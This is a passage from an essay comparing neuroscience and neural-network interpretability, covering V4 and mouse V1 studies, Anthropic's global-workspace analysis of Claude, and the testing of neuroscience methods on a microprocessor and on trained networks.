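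Grujičić and Illari compare the method to the biologist's practice of removing a part from an organism to study it in isolation. They also argue that the network's design alone cannot explain the result, since untrained networks perform at about chance.

But the intervention took place in the network, so it shows what a network can do with the recordings, not what the brain does with the same activity. Late layers may also be easier to replace, which might partly explain the good results there. A late layer needs only enough information to identify the object, while an early layer has to supply all the detail that the following layers process.

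The experiment required replacing a whole layer's activity at once, which the researchers could do in the network but nobody could do in a monkey's V4. The feedback explanation still needs to be tested in a brain, for example by silencing the later area and checking whether V4 still carries information about the kind of object.

### Why better control is not yet an explanation

Grujičić and Illari conclude that these two studies improved prediction and control but did not explain how brains recognise objects. They rely on an account of mechanisms by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in which researchers divide a system into parts, divide what it does into operations, and then work out which part performs which operation. Many divisions of either kind fit the evidence, so researchers gain confidence in both by matching parts with operations. In Bechtel's example, the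 visual system might have stored visual memories and the auditory system auditory ones. Researchers became confident that the brain has a centre for encoding memories only when they discovered what the hippocampus does.

By this standard, each study supplies part of an explanation. Bashivan and colleagues traced activity in V4 back to the images that cause it, but did not follow it forward to later areas or to the animal's behaviour. They also drove neurons beyond their usual range, which may reveal little about what they normally do. Sexton and Love followed brain activity forward to a decision, but that decision was only a label produced by the network.

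Bashivan and colleagues say that being able to control something is an important test of understanding it, though not the only one. Grujičić and Illari reply that the knowledge used for control was in the network, and that the scientists could use it without learning what the neurons contribute to recognising objects. This seems right, and is a good reason not to treat successful control as proof that the network and the brain share a mechanism.

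The two studies also differ on which layers match V4. Bashivan and colleagues followed the usual pairing of layers with brain areas, but Sexton and Love's results conflicted with that pairing. Grujičić and Illari think that inconsistent models are sometimes acceptable, but not when researchers are trying to discover a single mechanism.

The conflict may be less serious than it looks. Even if one layer predicts V4 well, other layers might too. Both experiments could have turned out as they did if V4 responds mainly to features of intermediate complexity and also receives information about objects from later areas. But a network that only passes information forward would then lack part of the mechanism, which supports Grujičić and Illari's verdict.

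Colaço and colleagues point out that a model can explain one aspect of vision without addressing others. A network might help to explain which images excite V4 neurons but explain little about how a monkey recognises a chair.

### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse

InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors are the best example of a finding about single units that later turned up in an animal. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) described similar neurons in mouse V1 in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They were studying the more general question of how an image can change without losing its effect on a neuron, and compared these neurons with the detectors only when discussing their results.

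On the first day of each experiment, researchers showed a mouse 5,100 photographs while imaging the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They call the trained model a digital twin. Unlike InceptionV1, which learned from labelled photographs, the digital twin learned from recordings of the mouse's neurons.

The researchers then used the twin to synthesise the image that should excite each neuron most. They also synthesised 20 other images, as different from one another as possible, that the twin predicted would each produce at least 85% of the maximum response. The next day they showed the mice the images and recorded from the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced an average of 75% of the response to the best image.

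For many neurons, the varied images all had the same pattern in one part of the neuron's receptive field, the area of the visual field where it responds. In the other part, they contained different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description in living mice with new images built from it. These produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images made entirely of texture produced 31%.

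About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part, which is how they resemble high-low frequency detectors. To test whether this preference helps the neurons respond to boundaries, Ding and colleagues gave the twin more than a million pieces of photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked. In the pieces that should excite a neuron most, the edge of the bird tended to line up with the division between the neuron's two parts.

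They then filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes of various widths and angles. The twin predicted that 99.1% of neurons would respond most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in stripe width for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The texture part generally lined up with the finer stripes, whether these filled the bird or the background, so the neurons seem to respond to the change in detail rather than to birds or objects as such.

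Recordings from living mice confirmed that the neurons have two parts with different preferences, but the preference for boundaries between stripes is a prediction of the twin. The twin predicted responses to the synthesised images well, with a median correlation of about 0.75 between predicted and recorded responses. The striped images are of a different kind, however, so it would be worth showing them to mice.

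The match with InceptionV1 is also incomplete. The mouse neurons prefer a particular pattern on the coarser side, a preference that Ding and colleagues do not describe in the network's detectors. The difference in detail also appeared in most of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, so it may be a general tendency of mouse V1 rather than a feature of a special type of neuron. A more direct comparison would test the mouse neurons and InceptionV1's detectors with the same striped images and measure how both responses change as the stripes on each side widen.

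Even with these reservations, this is the clearest transfer at the level of single units. Researchers described an unexpected response in a network and suggested that animals might have it too, and a different group then found something close to it in an animal. The second group was not looking for the detectors, so nobody adjusted the search until it produced them, which makes the result more convincing. But for the same reason, nobody had decided in advance how close the match had to be.

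Reading units exactly helped, mostly through the twin. In one search, Ding and colleagues ran 41 million pieces of natural images through it. Showing them all to a mouse for half a second each, with the pauses used in the experiment, would take about 427 days. Only 0.006% of the pieces should have excited a neuron as strongly as the synthesised images, so a set of 5,100 photographs would contain about 0.3 such images for an average neuron. The researchers would probably have missed the pattern without the twin, but they needed the mice to check its predictions.

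Researchers may eventually be able to compare the connections as well. Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with an electron-microscope map of its wiring. Among 706 connected pairs of neurons, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the sending neuron did. The pairs included only 19 sending neurons, but the researchers expect fuller maps to show how several inputs together produce the two-part structure. Researchers could then compare those inputs with the weights that produce a high-low frequency detector.

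### A theory of the brain tested on a language model

Findings can also carry over from brains to networks. Global workspace theory is meant to explain why people can report and reason about only a little of what their brains process. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so information must compete for entry. In the neuronal version of the theory, this entry is sudden and all-or-none, and is called ignition.

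Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar organisation in Claude, the company's language model. They used mainly the version called Sonnet 4.5. They did not study single units. Instead, they looked for directions in the residual stream that affect which words the model is likely to produce. For each layer they calculated

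J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of numbers that shows how small changes in h affect h_final. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Combining J with the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, gives one direction per token.

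The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. If moving along a direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one context and lowers it by 1.5 in each of two others, the average effect is zero. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the space of combinations of a few of these directions.

The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so changing them predictably alters what the model reports, but the directions also affect reasoning that the model does not put into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new idea 70% of the time.

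To compare the J-space with the rest of the activity, the researchers also used a different method to find a direction for each unspoken idea, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers prevented the idea from re-entering the J-space. This largely answers the objection that one can manipulate any direction, because a small component chosen in advance had much more effect than the large remainder.

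Other tasks did not depend on the J-space in this way. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This fits the theory's distinction between accessible information and automatic processing.

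The researchers then looked for structural signs of a workspace:

- The directions carried coherent content only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.
- About 25 directions were typically active at once in those layers, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity.
- The directions interacted with the weights of later components more broadly than other directions did, as one would expect if many processes read from them.

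They also tested for something like ignition by replacing the input for a country's name with a mixture of two countries:

input = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

The e's are the lists of numbers that normally represent the two names. When α is 0.4, activity in the early layers lies roughly 40% of the way from country B to country A. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activity stays close to one country or the other and switches sharply at some value of α. The researchers first measured this pattern without using the J-space, so it is not simply a product of their method.

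This is weaker evidence for a workspace than it may seem, because a network without one, such as a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, might also turn a gradual mixture into a clear choice as activity passes through its layers. Running the same test on simpler networks would show how unusual the sharp switch is. The researchers say it is unclear whether the competition they see resembles ignition in the brain.

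People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more than people given no instruction. Claude showed a similar pattern. When researchers told it to ignore a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept appeared in the J-space more often than when they had not mentioned it. However, merely mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as telling Claude to concentrate on it. The result may therefore show only that mentioning a concept makes it active, not that Claude tried and failed to suppress it.

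The Anthropic researchers claim that the J-space has many of the functional properties of the workspace described by the theory, but only some of its structure. They did not find clearly separate specialised processors in Claude, and the broadcasting they describe happens as activity passes forward through the layers, whereas in the brain it relies on loops between regions.

Anthropic is less careful in its own summary, where it says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when researchers prevented it from using its J-space. In the paper, removing the ten most active directions at each token, across enough layers, reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. But scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment judgements hardly changed, and the model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had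 to answer at once.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while Anthropic was still revising its paper, partly in response to their queries. This probably improved the experiments, but it makes the commentary less independent of the study than a review written afterwards. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, and Anthropic's researchers take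 no position on this either.

Access to the model mattered far more here than in the experiments on animals, because the model was the system the researchers wanted to learn about. They could calculate the effect of any direction and change it while leaving the rest of the activity alone. They used the theory of the brain to decide what to look for, but their evidence came from tests on Claude, so the results are not evidence that the theory is right about brains. The results do suggest checking whether a small part of the brain's activity also controls what people can report, but researchers would have to run that experiment on people.

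## Neuroscience methods tested on systems whose workings are known

Borrowing a method takes less justification than borrowing a finding, because researchers can first try the method on a machine they already understand and see whether it gives the right answer. They can't do this with a brain, because nobody knows the right answer.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines neuroscientists trying to understand computers. One of them collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few whose only fault is in the display, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to drive a screen, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

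Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Using microscope photographs, other researchers had mapped how the chip's 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, connect to one another. The map was accurate enough for the simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike.

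Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The adding circuit consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual neuroscience analyses would lead anyone towards this description.

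Jonas and Kording first lesioned every transistor, one at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, lesions to 200 stopped two, and lesions to 186 stopped one. Lesions to the rest made no difference. A neuroscientist might call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", but Jonas and Kording say this would be grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations that any program might use.

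Suppose one game adds 3 and 1 while starting up, and another adds 4 and 1. In binary, 011 + 001 requires carrying a 1 to the next column, but 100 + 001 does not. A faulty transistor that blocks the carry turns the first sum into 010, or 2, and leaves the second correct. The fault might stop the first game but not the second, even though the transistor is not specific to either game.

Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves, which show how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but the researchers know from the chip's design that none of the five they present as examples is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. For example, a transistor might switch on most often during a stage that happens to be bright.

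An analysis of the connections in one region of the chip sorted the transistors into types. One type contained transistors that store information, two contained mostly inverters, and another controlled access to three registers. These groups are real, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the groups don't explain how it processes an instruction. The wiring diagram was still needed to build the simulation.

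Other analyses produced both correct and incorrect results. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, another part of the chip. But for Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns, some of the patterns followed the chip's clock and one followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to the chip's operation, but finding them reveals little about what it computes.

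Jonas and Kording conclude that the analyses found structure but did not produce a satisfying understanding, even with complete data. Several of the results were true, but someone without the engineers' diagram could not have told them from the false ones. Many of the results looked much like published results about brains.

### Whether a chip is a fair test

Benster calls Jonas and Kording's article controversial in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* Jonas and Kording agree with the obvious objection that a brain is not a microprocessor. Neurons work far more slowly than transistors, but many more of them work at once, and each typically has many more inputs. Still, Jonas and Kording see little reason to think that any of their methods would work better on a brain. The chip should be easier to analyze, since it is small and deterministic and has only one kind of part.

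A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, makes a more specific objection. Engineers design the layers of a computer to be independent, so that people who write games need not think about transistors and the same program can run on different hardware. There is therefore no reason to expect to learn much about a game from a single transistor's activity. No part of a brain is independent in this way. Development and learning cannot redesign one part and leave its connections to the rest unchanged. They can only adjust neurons gradually while the whole system keeps working. The post suggests that this ties the activity of neurons more closely to the animal's surroundings and behaviour, which would explain why neuroscientists find neurons that respond to a particular actress.

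The post argues that trained networks resemble brains in this respect, because training also changes them gradually, based on how well the whole system performs. If so, methods that fail on a chip might work on a network.

The independence of the layers explains well why the lesion experiment failed, since it was meant to link transistors to games. But the Granger analysis examined how parts of the hardware affect one another, so the independence of the layers doesn't explain its errors, such as missing the accumulator's influence on the registers.

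The post also cites evidence from networks, including the many units researchers can interpret and the features they can use to steer a model. Steering is fairly good evidence that the methods have found something. Interpretable units are weaker evidence, because the five tuned transistors also had clear responses. The post acknowledges that people understand a microprocessor much better than a language model. A trained network is therefore a closer stand-in for a brain, but it is harder to check whether a method's results are right.

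### Testing the tools on trained networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Grace Lindsay proposes getting round this difficulty by testing neuroscientists' tools on trained networks, because researchers can observe every unit and change anything they like, and because networks share some basic properties with brains that a chip lacks. The network only has to satisfy the assumptions built into the tool, not work as the brain does. A good tool should reveal something about two different animals performing the same task even if they perform it differently, and Lindsay thinks the same is true of a network and a brain.

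Some neuroscience tools analyze kinds of activity that ordinary artificial networks lack. For example, neuroscientists study noise correlations, which are fluctuations that neurons share when an animal sees the same stimulus repeatedly. An ordinary network responds identically every time, so it has none. A researcher could add noise, but the results would then depend heavily on how they added it. Lindsay expects similar trouble with brain rhythms and with local field potentials, which are electrical signals from many neurons together. Jonas and Kording could imitate these on their chip because its transistors have positions and switch on and off over time.

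Lindsay's procedure for tools that do suit networks is to apply the tool, use the results to form a hypothesis about how the network works, and then test the hypothesis with an experiment. Lindsay grades the outcome on a four-level scale. The lowest grade is for results that show nothing or that nobody can interpret. The second is for results that offer some intuition but no clear next step, and the third is for results that suggest a specific experiment. A tool earns the highest grade only if the experiment confirms what the tool suggested.

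Lindsay's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits in images with different kinds of noise. The tool, demixed principal component analysis, looks for combinations of units that vary with one property of the input and not with others. If it finds some combinations that vary with the digit and others that vary with the noise, the researcher can remove the noise combinations from the network's activity. Lindsay expects the network to then classify digits more accurately if the tool's description of it is correct.

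That prediction may be too strong, because the noise might already have no effect on the network's output. Imagine two units with activations of d + n and d − n, where d depends on the digit and n on the noise. If d is 5 and n is 2, the activations are 7 and 3. Removing the noise makes both of them 5. If the next layer adds the two, it gets 10 either way, so removing the noise changes nothing even though the tool separated digit from noise perfectly. If the next layer has weights of 2 and 1, it gets 17 with the noise and 15 without, and removing the noise could help. The researcher therefore has to check the later weights before predicting the result, which is possible at least in an artificial network.

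Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how a trained network works. Researchers who know the answer may read it into their results, and if they test tools only on tidy artificial data, they may end up with tools that find only the kinds of mechanism they already had in mind. She also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and report every outcome, including failures.

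This is a good reason to test tools on trained networks, but known answers are still needed because a wrong hypothesis can predict an experiment correctly. In the earlier example of two networks, one with two active copies of a unit and one with a backup, every silencing experiment gave the same results in both. Someone who mistook one network for the other would still have predicted those results correctly.

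### What such tests have found

Lindsay cites the experiments in which silencing highly selective units did no more damage than silencing others, as a warning to neuroscientists who look for sharply tuned neurons. She also cites a 2019 study of recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. In that study, representational similarity analysis picked up differences unrelated to how the networks performed their task, while some features of how their activity changed over time were a more consistent guide to this.

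In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested lesion methods on a small network that plays an arcade game. They lesioned all its units and connections, and compared the effects of removing elements one at a time with those of removing several together. They were concerned that functions often depend on groups of interacting elements, and that damage in one place can have unknown effects elsewhere.

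*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* used simulated brain damage instead. It tested four methods on 41 models involving a single brain region and 50 involving two. Two methods consider each region separately, for example by comparing performance when the region is damaged and when it is intact. The other two consider regions together, and one uses the Shapley value, a measure of how much each member of a group contributes.

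The Shapley value can be worked out for the network with two active copies, where the output is the larger of h₁ and h₂. Starting with both units silenced, the researcher restores them one at a time, records how much the output rises at each step, and averages over every possible order. For h₁ this gives

½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5

The first bracket is the rise when h₁ is restored first, and the second is the rise when h₁ is restored after h₂. By symmetry, h₂ also gets 0.5. This clearly improves on silencing one unit at a time, which would have given both units a score of zero.

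But the Shapley value is also 0.5 for each unit in the network with a backup, although h₁ alone produces the output there until it is silenced. The Shapley value uses only lesions and their effects on the output, so it cannot replace recording h₂. This is easy to see here only because the mechanisms of both networks are known.

### Borrowing strategies from the life sciences

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend that interpretability researchers borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis as well as individual tools. They illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, it might use gears or silicon.

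He and colleagues say that interpretability has concentrated on the lowest level, and they often favour starting at the top, by finding out exactly what a model does before looking inside. In one study they cite, researchers showed image networks unnatural pictures, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant, and found that the networks relied more on texture than on shape. A unit that responds to photographs of cats may therefore be detecting their texture, which is a reason to hesitate before labelling it "cat".

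For He and colleagues, units are one kind of part among several, along with weights, attention heads and whole layers. They don't expect each unit or neuron to correspond to a single feature that people can name. Their proposal therefore doesn't rely on units and neurons being alike.

Double dissociation, a method He et al. describe, shows why borrowed methods are worth testing first. In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to part B impairs Y but not X. He et al. say this suggests a clear separation of function, but the pattern can also occur without one. For example, a lesion to one transistor might stop only Donkey Kong and a lesion to another only Space Invaders, though neither transistor is specialised for a game. The inference is safer when each task depends on a single operation, as Jonas and Kording recommend. They think they would have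 learned more from their lesions if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should investigate complex AI systems as biologists investigate organisms. A biologist divides what an organism does into simpler functions, looks for the parts that perform them, intervenes on those parts, and revises the account if the results contradict it. Kästner and Crook object to applying explanation methods separately to narrow questions, because the answers often don't combine into an account of how the system works.

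One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a written label on an object, such as "phone" on an apple, CLIP often classified the object by the label. A method that highlights the important part of an image would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. By studying the network more systematically, researchers found units sensitive to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

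Kästner and Crook warn against expecting functions to match units or layers neatly, since the relevant part may be a circuit that runs through many units. They argue that whether a network can be divided into functional parts is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how far a particular network can be divided only by trying. This is their reply to critics who might say that networks cannot be divided in this way at all.

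Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that biologists are poor guides because they haven't explained the brain. They reply that artificial networks have some of the advantages Olah describes, and that developers can design networks to be easier to study. But Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their chip, and it didn't help them much. Kästner and Crook's emphasis on coordination suggests that this may be partly because Jonas and Kording applied each analysis more or less by itself. An investigator who suspected that the chip contained adders could have fed it chosen numbers, followed the connections and lesioned the carry. Jonas and Kording say that knowing about adders would have let them search for one. Giving a similar chip to a team that didn't know its design would be a fair test of the biologists' strategy.

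### Circuits rebuilt by hand and answers built in

Kästner and Crook's main example is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. Researchers traced the detectors' connections back towards the image and described a circuit spanning five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Units that respond to simple edges feed units that respond to rough lines. These feed units for lines and early curves, which together feed the curve detectors. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this description. Both networks responded very similarly to the same images.

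Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It is certainly a harder test than labelling a unit. If the description had left out something essential, the hand-built detectors should have responded differently. The match shows that the described steps are enough to produce the responses, but other steps might be enough too. Damaging corresponding parts of the two networks and comparing the results would help rule these out. Replacing the original units in InceptionV1 with the hand-built ones would test whether the rest of the network can use them.

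A network with hand-set weights is also useful for testing methods, because its builder knows what every unit is for. A researcher could give the network to someone else without describing the units and see whether that person's analysis recovers what each one is for. This would answer part of Lindsay's objection, since the person doing the analysis wouldn't already know what the units do.

He and colleagues mention a related approach, in which researchers train networks on simple mathematical tasks such as modular division, where only the remainder matters. The researchers know which mathematical structures could solve the task, so they can look for signs of those structures in the network's activity. They can make a good guess at how the network works but can't be certain, because training may produce a solution they hadn't considered.

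Longon and colleagues (2025) and Korznikov and colleagues (2026) also tested sparse autoencoders against known answers, but they built features into the data, not circuits into a network. Korznikov and colleagues needed their list of true directions to tell how many the autoencoders had missed, because nobody could have worked that out from the reconstructions. Even a method that recovered every direction would pass only part of a test based on a known circuit, which also requires finding how one feature produces another.

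### What full access is worth

Having complete access to a system does not mean understanding it. Jonas and Kording's simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second the chip ran. Researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues point out that the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour.

Lindsay notes that when neuroscientists can't explain a recording, they often attribute it to inputs from a region they didn't record or to chemicals that alter how neurons respond. Researchers who study an artificial network have recorded everything, so if they still can't explain it, the problem lies with their methods or their ideas.

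Transistors were the easiest parts of the chip to record, but engineers explain the chip in terms of registers and adders and mostly leave individual transistors out. Likewise, the units of a neural network are easy to record, but that doesn't make them the right parts to explain the network with.

When a method is tested on an artificial network, its failure is usually more informative to neuroscientists than its success. If it misleads researchers who have complete, noiseless recordings of a system that meets the method's assumptions, neuroscientists have little reason to trust it with noisy recordings of a few hundred neurons. A method that succeeds may have needed the complete recordings. Researchers can check this by hiding most of the units, adding noise and running the analysis again.
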